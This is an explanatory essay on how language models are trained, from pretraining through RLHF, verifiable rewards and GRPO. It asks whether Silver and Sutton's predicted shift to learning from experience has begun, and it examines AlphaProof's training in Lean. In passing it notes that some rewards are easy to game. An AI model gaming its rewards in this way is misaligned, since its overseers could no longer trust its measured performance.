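# Has the shift from human data to experience already begun in large language models?

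## What do language models learn from, and in which stages?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters, which developers adjust during training. They do this in several stages, using books and web pages, worked answers, people's ratings, and the model's own attempts at tasks and the results of those attempts.

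In April 2025 the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton wrote that AI is moving from human data to experience, and that this shift "may have already started" even in language models. Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial and error, in which attempts that earn more reward become more likely. Human data is text, worked examples, ratings and preferences that people produced and that developers use for training. Experience is data that a model generates by acting in an environment and observing what follows. Training stages do not fit neatly into these two categories, because the task, the behaviour and the judgment of that behaviour can come from different sources within a single stage.

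### Pretraining

In pretraining, the model predicts the next token at every position in an enormous body of text. Given "water boils at a hundred", it might assign a probability of 0.6 to "degrees" and spread the rest over thousands of alternatives. Training then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the formal objective as maximising the sum of log P(x_t | x_1 … x_(t−1)) over all positions t. A token that the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds −0.69 to that sum and one that it gave 0.01 adds −4.6, so the less probable the model thought a token was, the more that token lowers the sum.

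The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training a model on about 12 trillion tokens: 10 trillion from a broad mixture, another trillion from the higher-quality part of the same corpus, and 0.9 trillion that extended the length of text the model can handle at once and introduced reasoning and agent data. Many developers now follow general pretraining with a shorter stage on specialised text, which they call mid-training. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller model whose mid-training used roughly 100 billion tokens of science and reasoning material, after 7.1 trillion tokens of general pretraining.

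In pretraining, the text supplies both the questions and the correct answers, so nobody writes exercises or marks them. People wrote most of this text. The result is the base model, which continues text fluently but has no particular tendency to do what a user asks. It may follow a question with more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. All later training is called post-training.

### Imitation, and learning from preferences

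The classic recipe for turning a base model into an assistant comes from OpenAI. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had 40 contractors write good answers to prompts, some submitted by customers and others made up by the contractors. The resulting training set had about 13,000 prompts. The team then trained the base model GPT-3 to reproduce the answers. This is usually called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and it is still next-token prediction, only on examples of the wanted behaviour.

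People no longer need to write those examples. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a post-training recipe from Amazon, used 9.01 million samples from 17 public datasets and no newly commissioned human annotation. Several of the datasets contain answers that other models wrote, including DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A model at this stage may therefore copy a person's behaviour or another model's, but it does not try anything itself in either case.

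With reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model begins to learn from its own answers. Ouyang and colleagues had their fine-tuned model produce several answers to the same prompt and asked the contractors to rank them. They used rankings on 33,000 prompts to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. The language model then answered 31,000 further, unlabelled prompts. The reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the language model towards answers with higher scores. The contractors preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

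RLHF is therefore a mixture. The model produces the behaviour, and learns from its own attempts, but the standard it learns to meet is people's judgement, at one remove. (Some developers skip the trial and error and train on the comparisons directly, a method called direct preference optimisation.)

### Rewards that a program can check

For some tasks, answers can be checked without asking a person to judge them. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) gave the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to training in which the model earns a reward only if a check shows that its answer is correct. In the simplest form, the reward is 1 if the final answer matches a reference answer and 0 otherwise. For programming, the checker may run tests, and for tasks with a fixed output format, it may use a parser.

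The program needs a reference to check the model's answers against, and people often supply it. Lambert and colleagues used mathematics problems from GSM8K and MATH, two collections of school and competition problems with known solutions. People had written the problems and determined the right answers, the model attempted the problems, and a program marked the attempts. This kind of RLVR therefore also combines human data with experience, but people contribute only at the start, whereas in RLHF they also contribute at the end.

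Many developers now also have a model grade answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria. This grader is neither a person nor a test that returns true or false, and its grades are easier to game. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes training on verifiable or rubric-graded rewards as a standard stage of post-training.

### Environments with tools

An environment is the setting in which a model acts during RL. It consists of a task, tools, a state that changes and a way of scoring the result. In about the simplest case, a mathematics problem with an answer checker, the model writes one answer and receives only a numerical score.

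The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a fuller example, a coding agent from the software company Cursor. Its environment is a codebase and an isolated container for running code. The model receives a request and takes an action, such as opening a file, editing it, or running a shell command. The tool's response is added to the text the model reads before choosing its next action. Some actions change the files that later actions work with. One complete attempt, from the prompt to the final state of the codebase, is called a rollout. The reward depends on whether the code is correct, succinct and in line with good engineering practice.

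Even a single model can train on some tasks that come from people and others that models wrote. For *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek mined 24,667 coding tasks from bug reports and fixes that people had posted for their own purposes on the code-hosting site GitHub. A model set up the software environment for each task, and DeepSeek kept the environment only if the known fix made at least one failing test pass and broke no test that had passed before. Another 50,275 tasks used a real web search, but models wrote the questions. For a further 4,417 tasks, a model built nearly everything: a small database, tools for querying it, the task, and the program that checks the solution. One example, which is hard to solve but easy to check, asks for a plan for a three-day trip from Hangzhou with no repeated city, hotel or restaurant and with spending limits that depend on the price of the second night's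 hotel.

| Stage | Who supplied the task | Who produced the behaviour | Who or what judged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Nobody separately; the text itself poses it | Mostly people, as writers of the text | The token that actually came next |
| Imitation of examples | People or a model | People or another model | Whoever selected the examples |
| RLHF | People, such as users and contractors | The model in training | People, through a reward model |
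| RLVR | Often people, with a reference answer | The model in training | A program |
| RL in environments with tools | People or a model | The model in training, in exchange with the tools | A program, or a model with a rubric |

The rows list the methods in the order that is easiest to understand, but developers arrange them differently. Chang and colleagues started with reasoning and coding, followed by instruction following, three kinds of tool use, and finally RLHF, because they wanted to train the model as briefly as possible on a reward that is easy to game. NVIDIA also ended the reinforcement learning of its *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) with RLHF. DeepSeek merged reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences into one stage for DeepSeek-V3.2, because training in separate stages tends to make a model lose earlier skills.

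### One update, with numbers

Reinforcement learning requires a rule for turning scores into changes to the model's parameters. A widely used one is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). "Policy" here means the model, viewed as something that chooses actions. An earlier rule, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), requires an additional network, typically about as large as the model, to estimate how much reward to expect. With GRPO, the model instead attempts the same question several times, and the group's average score serves as the estimate.

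Suppose there are eight attempts and a checker passes two. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25. Their standard deviation, a measure of how far they spread around the mean, is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each attempt gets an "advantage", which is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation:

- correct attempt: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73
- wrong attempt: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58

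Every token in an attempt is given that attempt's advantage. The update makes the tokens of the two correct attempts more probable in the places where they occurred, and those of the six wrong attempts less probable. The two advantages of +1.73 balance the six of −0.58, so the effects on anything all eight attempts share roughly cancel, leaving the difference between the successes and the failures. The advantage is the same regardless of how a correct attempt reached its answer, so a muddled step in it also gets +1.73. *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of Large Language Models*, by Hao, Chen and colleagues, describes this as a weakness of any reward based only on the final answer.

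If all eight attempts fail, the mean is 0, each reward equals the mean, and every advantage is 0, so the rewards provide no direction for updating the model. The same happens if all eight succeed. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that with right-or-wrong rewards the standard deviation directly scales the update. It is 0.5 for an even split, 0.433 for two successes in eight, 0.331 for one, and 0 for a unanimous group. If the model solves a problem with probability p, a group of eight is unanimous with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. That is under 1% for a problem the model solves half the time, 66% for a problem it solves 5% of the time, and above 99% for a problem it solves 0.1% of the time. Across 215,608 mathematics problems with measured success rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of wasted groups at 44%.

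So the method depends on a model that already succeeds sometimes, and developers select tasks accordingly. *DAPO* (2025) discards groups of attempts that are all right or all wrong and draws new ones until the batch is full. Chang and colleagues dropped prompts that their model always solved and, in most stages, those it never solved. DeepSeek kept only those model-built agent tasks that its model could solve at least once in a hundred attempts (a pass@100 above zero). The need for some initial success is also a reason why imitation generally comes first. Hao and colleagues give the example of a weak base model that answers a problem with "I am an LLM" and would hardly ever earn a reward, however many times it tried.

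DeepSeek-V3.2 and Composer 2 use a variant of the rule that subtracts the mean but skips the division. In the example, this would give +0.75 and −0.25. Cursor's researchers found that when all attempts are equally correct, the division magnifies trivial differences in secondary rewards, such as those for style. GRPO can also use scores from a trained reward model instead of a program, as in DeepSeekMath, which used 64 attempts for each question.

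The attempts in such a group are on-policy data, meaning that they come from the same version of the model that is learning from them. Strictly, this is true for only one update, because the update changes the model. Engineers relax this requirement to train faster. DeepSeek generates a large batch of attempts and uses it for several updates, masking out failed attempts that differ too much from what the current model would do. Cursor generates attempts and trains the model at the same time, and can load new parameters in the middle of an attempt. Imitation does not use on-policy data, because its examples show what someone else would have done.

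### Text that a model wrote

Synthetic data is training text written by a model. Most of it is not experience, even though no person wrote it, because it doesn't record interaction with an environment.

Text that a model generates from human documents needs its own category, because it is neither fresh human data nor experience. NVIDIA's work on Indian languages is a clear case. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that the company produced about 2.83 trillion tokens of text in 22 languages and used only a small selection to train the Super model. For the twelve main languages, a model called Gemma translated English documents, compared each translation with its source, and scored it from 0 to 100. Translations that scored 75 or more were kept, and the rest were rewritten and checked again. NVIDIA concedes that a model which judges its own translations may favour them. The content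 comes from the English documents, so it is human knowledge, but no human chose the new words. The text isn't experience either, because the model didn't act on anything outside itself and find out what happened.

Some synthetic text does record experience. When a model runs a program, reads the error message and tries again, the transcript includes an error message that the model did not make up. NVIDIA included such agent trajectories in the mid-training of Nemotron 3.5 Super, along with code repositories and build logs. Chang and colleagues used about 549,000 coding-agent samples in their imitation stage. They trained the model to predict the agent's reasoning and actions, and included the tools' replies only as context. In both cases, the model in training learns to copy an agent that has already attempted the task, and gets no feedback on actions of its own.

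## What was claimed, and what would count as a beginning?

*Welcome to the Era of Experience*, by David Silver and Richard Sutton, combines a confident forecast about AI in general with a more cautious remark about language models. Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go. Sutton, who supervised Silver's doctorate, invented several of the main techniques of reinforcement learning and won the 2024 Turing Award. They wrote the essay as a chapter for *Designing an Intelligence*, an MIT Press book that was still forthcoming when rustj discussed the essay in *The Shape of the Ask* in 2026.

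### Why human data might not be enough

Silver and Sutton's argument starts with a shortage of text good enough to improve a strong model, which learns little from another ordinary web page. They write that developers have used most of this text or soon will, and that the knowledge they can extract from it in mathematics, coding and science is approaching a limit. They also call progress from supervised learning on human data alone "demonstrably slowing", but give no figures.

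Silver and Sutton's second worry would remain even with unlimited text. A model that imitates people can become as competent as they are, but nobody's writing contains the proof of an unproved theorem. Human ratings have a similar limit. If raters don't recognize that an unusual idea is good, they mark it down, and training makes such ideas rarer. Silver and Sutton say only that imitation "likely cannot" produce superhuman intelligence across many important topics. They are right to hedge, since a model trained on the literature of every field might connect two results when no single person knew both.

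They also argue that the data that replaces human text must improve as the agent does. If a program writes algebra problems of a fixed difficulty, a model that can solve them all learns nothing more from the rewards. An agent that acts in an environment produces different data as it gets stronger. A good chess player reaches positions that a beginner never sees, and a program that plays against itself also gets a better opponent each time it improves. But a coding agent with a fixed list of bugs to repair has no such opponent and will run out of bugs to learn from. Acting in an environment therefore gives an agent an endless supply of useful data only if someone or something keeps finding harder tasks.

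Reinforcement learning had worked this way before language models. Programs mastered backgammon, Go and StarCraft II by playing against themselves, in what Silver and Sutton call the era of simulation. Those were closed problems with one exact reward, such as winning, and researchers could not extend the approach to open-ended tasks. Text covers nearly everything people do, so models trained on it were far more general, and most of the field moved to them. Silver and Sutton think AI lost the ability to discover knowledge for itself in the process. They want to recover that ability and keep the generality.

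### The four features

Silver and Sutton expect agents in the era of experience to differ from language models in four ways, the most basic being the length of their experience. A language model usually starts each conversation with little or nothing from the last one. An experiential agent would have a single stream of actions and observations and keep adapting for months or years, so it could pursue goals that take that long. A health assistant connected to a user's wearable devices could follow their sleep and activity over many months and change its advice as the trends changed. It could also accept a step that brought no immediate benefit, or even a small loss.

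The agent's actions and observations would be grounded, meaning it would act on its surroundings instead of mainly exchanging text with a person. It might run code, operate a computer through the interface people use, point a telescope or move a robotic arm. Silver and Sutton saw some of this already happening in 2025, in models that learned from running their own code and prototype agents that could use a computer.

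A grounded reward measures what an action led to. It can come from a person, such as someone who eats a cake made from an agent's recipe and reports whether it was tasty. An expert who marks the recipe after reading it does not supply a grounded reward, because the expert judges it before the cake is made. In the design Silver and Sutton sketch, people would still choose the goal but would no longer mark each action. A user states a goal such as "improve my fitness", a neural network turns measurements of heart rate, sleep and steps into a reward, and the user's reports of satisfaction gradually correct the network.

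Reasoning would change too. Language models reason step by step in language they learned from people, and may inherit people's mistakes. Silver and Sutton give the example of an agent trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago, which might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on the thought of 300 years ago, which might have used Newton's mechanics. People replaced such views by testing them against the world. Silver and Sutton want agents to do the same using a world model, which predicts the consequences of an agent's actions and which the agent corrects when the predictions are wrong. They also think that better ways of reasoning than human language surely exist, and that an agent could find them by trial and error.

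It is hard to say whether RLVR on mathematics problems meets these conditions, since people determined the right answers beforehand. Silver and Sutton include training that favours reasoning which reaches the experts' answer in their description of the era of human data. Yet they also present DeepSeek's work on informal mathematics as a sign of the new era, and they don't explain what distinguishes the two cases. The reward from running a program to see whether it works is more clearly grounded, because the result depends on what the program does.

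### "Imminent", or already started?

Silver and Sutton describe the timing of the transition in more than one way. They write that it "may have already started", even for language models, and mention two mathematical examples, DeepMind's theorem prover AlphaProof and DeepSeek's reasoning model. A few pages later they call the transition "imminent", and they also write that experience "will become the dominant medium of improvement".

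These statements are consistent if they refer to different things. The two examples are systems that improved at mathematics by learning from data they generated themselves. "Imminent" comes at the end of a passage about agents that act in streams of real-world experience and get their rewards from many real-world signals, which covers most of the four features. On this interpretation, Silver and Sutton thought in April 2025 that the shift had perhaps begun, but that experience was not yet the main source of improvement and agents with all four features were still to come.

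The essay's only graph does not settle whether the shift has begun. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* describes a curve from 2014 to 2024 that peaks around AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, and rises again with AlphaProof. In the caption, Silver and Sutton call it a "sketch chronology" whose vertical axis "suggests" the proportion of the field's effort and computation that goes to reinforcement learning, and they cite no measurements for it. Even a measured curve would not settle the question, because reinforcement learning includes RLHF, which they assign to the era of human data, and because a field can put much of its effort and computation into a method without getting much improvement from it.

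Two footnotes make the claim easier to satisfy. In the first, Silver and Sutton define reinforcement learning broadly enough that an algorithm may adapt "by any means", including in context. A model adapts in context when something it has just read changes what it does next, while its parameters stay the same. A coding agent does this when it reads an error message and corrects its program.

In the second footnote, they write that experience and human data "are not exact opposites". A dog learns entirely from experience, but people are part of that experience. By the same reasoning, when an agent writes a program and a user reports that it crashed, the report can be experience for the agent, whereas a contractor's preference between two programs that nobody has run is human data.

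### Three readings of the claim

People can agree on every fact about how a developer trained a model and still disagree about whether the shift has started. They could be judging at least three different claims, labeled "begun", "dominant" and "full" in the table. "Frontier" models are the most capable ones at a given time.

| Reading | What it claims | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
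| Begun | Some improvement in frontier language models comes from experience | Training in environments improves a model on new tasks by more than an equal amount of further imitation would | The advantage disappears when the comparison is fair, for instance when the other model gets as much computation |
| Dominant | Most of the improvement comes from experience | Most of the gain from one model to the next comes from reinforcement learning with grounded rewards | Better base models or better human data account for most of the gain |
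| Full | All four of Silver and Sutton's features are present | A model in use learns over months from the measured consequences of its actions, and reasons in ways that people did not teach it | Models stop learning at release, or learn only from short tasks with prescribed answers |

One clear case is enough for the "begun" reading, but a model learning from its own answers isn't sufficient. Models trained with RLHF already did so in 2022, with rewards based on judging answers before their consequences were known, a practice Silver and Sutton want to leave behind. If RLHF counted, the shift would have started three years before they wrote that it might have.

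The "dominant" reading requires a way to divide the credit. Suppose a base model scores 30 on a coding test, imitation raises the score to 40, and reinforcement learning raises it to 70. Reinforcement learning then accounts for 30 of the 40 points gained since pretraining, but only 30 of the 70 points in total. If the same reinforcement learning would achieve nothing with an untrained network, the last 30 points also depended on pretraining, and any division of the credit is partly a matter of convention. Silver and Sutton write about the medium of *improvement*, so the gains from one model to the next match their words most closely. They separately predict that experience will "dwarf the scale" of human data. That could happen much sooner than experience becomes the dominant source of improvement, since a developer can generate an enormous number of attempts from which a model learns very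 little.

SemiAnalysis, a firm of industry analysts, writes that OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and that for 18 months its models improved only through post-training and more computation for reinforcement learning. If this is right, better pretraining can't explain those gains. But post-training also includes imitation and human ratings, so experience may account for much less than the whole improvement. The firm also says that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google gained significantly from larger-scale pretraining in this period. This account supports fairly well the claim that the shift has begun, but it supports the claim that experience is dominant at most for OpenAI during those 18 months.

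"Full" is the most demanding reading, because a system can have some of the features without the others. Cursor's coding agent partly has the grounded actions and rewards, but it trains on separate attempts at separate tasks, which is far from a single stream of experience lasting years.

### The case that language models are the way there

In a passage that Silver and Sutton quote, DeepSeek's researchers argue strongly for reinforcement learning on language models, writing that developers need only give a model the right incentives and it "autonomously develops advanced problem-solving strategies". The Decoder interpreted Silver and Sutton's essay as a claim that the shift was under way, and gave as an example OpenAI's Deep Research, whose underlying model, o3, was trained by reinforcement learning on browsing and reasoning tasks.

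Opinion inside the American laboratories is harder to determine. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, some researchers at DeepMind and many at Anthropic and OpenAI still believe that language models can go a long way. They need not accept any of the three readings, since they might be optimistic because they expect better pretraining. Jerry Tworek helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models, which are some of the best-known examples of reinforcement learning on language models, but he regards continuous learning as one of the last missing pieces. He has left OpenAI to found Core Automation.

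The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argued the point with Sutton in *Richard Sutton* in September 2025. Patel proposed that imitation gives a model a reasonable first idea of how to approach a problem, so it gets some answers right and reinforcement learning can build on those successes. This fits GRPO, which needs some initial success.

Sutton did not accept this. He thinks intelligence consists in achieving goals, and he doesn't count predicting the next token as a goal, because the prediction doesn't affect which token comes. Without a goal, he argued, no response is right or wrong, so what a model picks up from text cannot be prior knowledge, because there is nothing for it to be knowledge of. He added that language models don't adjust when something unexpected happens.

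Sutton's argument about goals applies to pretraining, but not to RLVR, which does make some answers right and others wrong. Patel raised this objection, citing a model that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton partly agreed, saying that in mathematics such systems "can have a goal to find the proof". But he thinks mathematics is a special case, because a system can work out the consequences of mathematical assumptions by computation, whereas it has to learn the consequences of actions in the physical world. Programming seems to lie in between. The rules of a programming language are known exactly, yet even an expert often has to run a large program to find out what it will do.

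In a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel described imitation learning as reinforcement learning with episodes one token long. That description leaves out the part of experience that matters most to Sutton, which is that an agent's action affects what it observes next. In pretraining, the next piece of text is the same whatever the model predicts. Patel also said he expects language models to reach artificial general intelligence first, and that the systems they then build will almost certainly follow Sutton's vision. If so, Sutton would be right about what eventually replaces language models but wrong to call them a poor starting point.

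### Do Sutton's later statements fit the essay?

In a lecture in Singapore on 6 June 2025, about two months after the essay, Sutton predicted that people would one day see language models as a "momentary fixation", according to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025). The article also lists AlphaProof among the examples of progress in learning from experience. Sutton made a similar argument in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. In *强化学习之父* ("The father of reinforcement learning"), 金 (2026) reports for the Chinese business outlet Yicai that Sutton said language models lacked goals and rewards, the use of human data had reached its limit, and AI was now entering the era of experience. He again cited AlphaProof in support.

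So Sutton has continued to say that the shift is happening while dismissing the systems in which, according to the essay, it may have started. He can hold both views because the essay's two examples come from mathematics, and he has conceded that a mathematical system can have a goal. He can therefore accept the examples and still deny that language models in general learn from experience. But mathematical systems and language models aren't entirely separate, since AlphaProof combines a pretrained language model with AlphaZero's learning algorithm, as The Decoder explains.

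His views on learning in context are harder to reconcile with the essay. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sonya Huang, a partner at the venture capital firm, pointed out that AI assistants keep memories about their users and learn in context. "Their weights never change," Sutton replied, referring to most of a model's parameters. An agent that adapts in context to feedback from its environment is already learning from experience according to the essay's first footnote, so Sutton now asks for more than the definition he published in 2025.

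He also seems to have a lower opinion of language models as a foundation. Silver and Sutton wrote that "today's technology" was already powerful enough to build on, with appropriately chosen algorithms. Five months later Sutton told Patel that language models start in the wrong place. He agreed that researchers could in principle begin with human knowledge and then switch to a method that scales better. But he said this had always turned out badly in practice because people get locked into the first approach, though he admitted he was speculating about the psychology. The two statements may be consistent, since "today's technology" could refer to reinforcement learning methods as much as to language models.

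By the time of the podcast with Sequoia Capital, the disagreement had narrowed. Sutton said that prior knowledge and learning should work together, and put language models at 20 to 25 percent of intelligence. Javed, the co-founder of Sutton's company, had no objection to any amount of pretraining and post-training, as long as the model kept learning afterwards. He accepted that two Cursor products, Tab and Composer, learn continually, because Cursor updates their weights with data from users, although he considers its method inefficient. That is close to an admission that the shift has begun in language models.

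### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Silver and Sutton have each started a company to build the kind of agent they described. Silver played a central role in building Google's Gemini language models, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round*, but he considers such models fundamentally limited because their knowledge comes from people. He left DeepMind for Ineffable Intelligence, a London company. Fortune (2026) found in the British business registry that the company was formed in November 2025 and that Silver became a director on 16 January 2026. He says he wants to build a superintelligence that never stops learning and discovers "the foundations of all knowledge" for itself.

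In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin announced Sequoia's investment and summarised the company's method as "No pre-training. No imitation." That is more radical than Silver and Sutton's essay, in which they expected a small amount of human data to make a large amount of autonomous learning possible. AlphaProof, for example, started from about a hundred thousand human proofs before it generated a hundred million of its own.

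Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab to work on learning that never stops. Their first obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which updating a network on a new example damages what it has already learned. As Javed explained to Sequoia Capital, Cursor avoids this by collecting data from many users and making one update from the whole batch, but an agent with only its own stream of experience can't do that. Oak proposes that the network learn a separate step size for each weight, which controls how far a single example can move that weight. Most step sizes would be tiny, so a new example would change only the weights that needed to change. The network would also keep adding new units with random weights, because ordinary training eventually uses up the initial randomness and leaves the network with less variety to work with. Javed thinks these algorithms could give a language model continual learning,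 but only if developers used them to train a new model from the beginning.

The two companies appear to disagree about simulation. Huang and Lin write that Ineffable's agent will learn "in a world built to teach it". Sutton told Sequoia Capital that any simulation is microscopic compared with the real world, and called using synthetic data "a big mistake". When Huang objected that self-driving car companies have trained successfully in simulation, Javed asked how many engineers it had taken to build the simulator and fix it whenever it was wrong. He wants agents to learn their own models of the world and correct them from experience. His objection would also apply to much reinforcement learning on language models, because developers build the environments and select the tasks. It is a weaker objection to the "begun" reading, since a model can learn from its own actions in an environment that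 someone else built.

In the same conversation, Sutton said that no AI system had learned a model of its world and then planned with it, though he allowed that there might be a counterexample. The essay's own bibliography lists one, a paper by Schrittwieser, Silver and others on mastering Atari, Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model. Javed immediately narrowed Sutton's claim to systems that discover their own abstractions, which is easier to defend.

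Both companies are at an early stage. Ineffable raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, and by September it had six further co-founders, four of them from DeepMind (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). By June it had chosen Google Cloud to supply its computing infrastructure (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). Oak Lab plans to start with a handful of people, and Sutton hopes for much better continual learning within "the next couple years". Neither company appears to have published a research result by early October 2026. If Ineffable succeeds without pretraining, it will show that an AI system can do without human text, but not how much language models already trained on that text now gain from experience.

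## Do AlphaProof and DeepSeek-R1 show what they were cited for?

Silver and Sutton cite AlphaProof and DeepSeek's reasoning model as evidence that AI had begun to improve at mathematics by learning from data it generated itself. Google DeepMind (2024) announced AlphaProof in July 2024 but published its methods only in November 2025, seven months after Silver and Sutton's essay. DeepSeek released its paper in January 2025, and a version appeared in *Nature* that September. Both accounts come from the developers. DeepMind concedes that most academic groups probably couldn't train at AlphaProof's scale, but DeepSeek estimated that the computing for its reasoning model cost only about $294,000. That figure excludes the cost of the base model, which anyone can download.

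### Lean as an environment

AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step. A user states a theorem and proves it with short commands called tactics, while Lean displays the available facts and the remaining goals. Suppose the theorem is that if "P and Q" is true, then "Q and P" is true. One tactic adds "P and Q" to the available facts and leaves "Q and P" as the goal. Another splits that goal into two goals, Q and P, and each follows from the available fact. When no goals remain, a core program called the kernel checks the whole proof.

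*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) treats proving theorems in Lean as an RL environment. The state is what Lean displays, an action is a tactic, and Lean's response is the next state. Each tactic gives a reward of −1, so shorter proofs score better. When a goal splits, only the longest branch counts. If one branch needs three more tactics and the other needs five, the state before the split is worth −6 (one for the split and five for the longer branch). This rewards splitting a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

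AlphaProof learns from experience in a fairly strict sense, because what it observes depends on what it just did. Its reward is also easier to call grounded than one for matching an expert's answer, since Lean can accept a proof nobody has written before.

### The search for a proof

AlphaProof's neural network has 3 billion parameters, which is small for a language model. It reads the current state, suggests tactics, and estimates how many steps remain. A search program adapted from AlphaZero tries the suggestions in Lean and builds a tree of partial proofs. To decide where to look next, it starts at the top of the tree and repeatedly picks the tactic *a* with the highest value of

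Q(s,a) + c(s) · π(a|s)^(1/τ) · √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (N(s,a) + 1)

Here *s* is the current state and N(s,a) is the number of times the search has already tried tactic *a* there. Q is 0.99^(n−1), where n is the search's estimate of how many steps the proof still needs. Q is 1 for one remaining step, 0.90 for eleven and 0.61 for fifty-one. The rest of the formula keeps the search from settling on one tactic too early by raising the score of a rarely tried tactic as others are tried more. The factor c(s) controls the strength of this effect.

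The probability π that the network gave the tactic has little influence at this point. Hubert and colleagues set τ to 200, so even a tactic with a probability of 0.001 keeps a factor of 0.97. The network guides the search mostly through the tactics it suggests, six at a time, and its estimates of the remaining steps.

When the search reaches the edge of the tree, the network suggests new tactics, Lean rejects the invalid ones, and the program updates its estimates along the path. If a goal has split into parts, the search favours the part that looks hardest, because the proof must include all the parts.

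### Learning from its own proofs

DeepMind first trained the network on about 300 billion tokens of public code and mathematical text, then trained it to imitate about 300,000 steps from Mathlib, a human-written library of formal mathematics. Each step pairs a proof state with the tactic a person used there.

In the main RL stage, a scheduling program gives AlphaProof a formal statement to prove or disprove. If the search succeeds, the steps are added to the training data, and the network learns to predict the tactics that worked and the number of steps that remained. AlphaProof discards failed attempts, whereas GRPO also learns from them by making their tokens less probable. The successful steps can include tactics to which the network assigned low probability before the search tried them. The next version of the network suggests such tactics sooner, so the same amount of search gets further.

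Mathematics has no single starting position like Go's empty board, so DeepMind needed a great many problems. It used a version of its Gemini language model to translate about 1 million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements, with several translations of each problem. In a test on fifty Olympiad problems, the model's first translation was correct 60% of the time. A wrong translation can still be useful in training because it is usually a different statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove.

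The scheduler mostly picks statements that are new or that AlphaProof solves only sometimes. It rarely picks a statement that AlphaProof has proved twelve times in a row, and never picks one that has been disproved. This keeps training challenging as AlphaProof improves, but the supply of statements is limited. By the end of training, AlphaProof had proved or disproved all but a small fraction of them.

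This stage used about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU is one of Google's AI chips). Afterwards AlphaProof could solve about 30% of past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) with only 300 steps of search. Hubert and colleagues say earlier versions could not match that even with vastly more search. The network had only imitated people before this stage, so the improvement came from its own proofs. The imitation stage used far less computation, about 10 TPU-days, but it had already gone through the 300,000 human steps about seven times, and many more passes probably would not have achieved much. The network needed more formal proofs, which RL produced.

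### A hundred thousand proofs against a hundred million

Silver and Sutton write that AlphaProof started with about a hundred thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more. Hubert and colleagues give neither number. They report 300,000 single proof steps, which would correspond to a hundred thousand proofs if the average proof had three steps, and 80 million problems. They give no total for the proofs AlphaProof found.

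A hundred million proofs is nonetheless plausible. AlphaProof settled most of the 80 million statements and could prove the same one many times. Spread over a hundred million proofs, 80,000 TPU-days is about 69 seconds of one chip's time per proof, including time spent on failed attempts. That is short but possible for a pool with many easy problems, since the finished system solved 96% of a set of high-school competition problems with two minutes for each.

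Human steps also made up 10% of every batch of training data, according to Hubert and colleagues, and the other 90% came from AlphaProof's own proofs and disproofs. Over a million batches of 4,096 steps each, the network trained on about 3.7 billion self-generated examples and 410 million human ones, counting repeats, which is a ratio of nine to one. The essay's ratio of a thousand to one compares how many proofs existed, not how often the network trained on them.

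Both ratios also leave out most of what people contributed:

| Ingredient | Approximate amount | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | 300 billion tokens | Public code and mathematical writing |
| Formal proof steps to imitate | 300,000 | People who contributed to Mathlib |
| Problems in ordinary language | 1 million | Mostly people |
| Formal statements | 80 million | A Gemini model, translating those problems |
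| Examples for the translator | 2,500 problems, 50 of them with written reasoning | Experts in Lean |
| Proofs and disproofs found in RL | No published total | AlphaProof |

AlphaProof is good evidence that a system can learn to prove theorems mostly from proofs it found itself. But it did not work out which theorems were worth trying, and it depended on a language model trained on human text to translate them into formal statements. The translation used about 100,000 TPU-days, more than the main RL stage.

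### Practising on easier versions

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof keeps training after receiving the problem. Gemini writes variants, such as simpler cases, generalisations, intermediate results that might help, and analogous problems. DeepMind gave Gemini 791 example pairs to show what a useful variant looks like. Gemini then writes more variants based on the most promising ones, for up to fifteen rounds, until there are hundreds of thousands.

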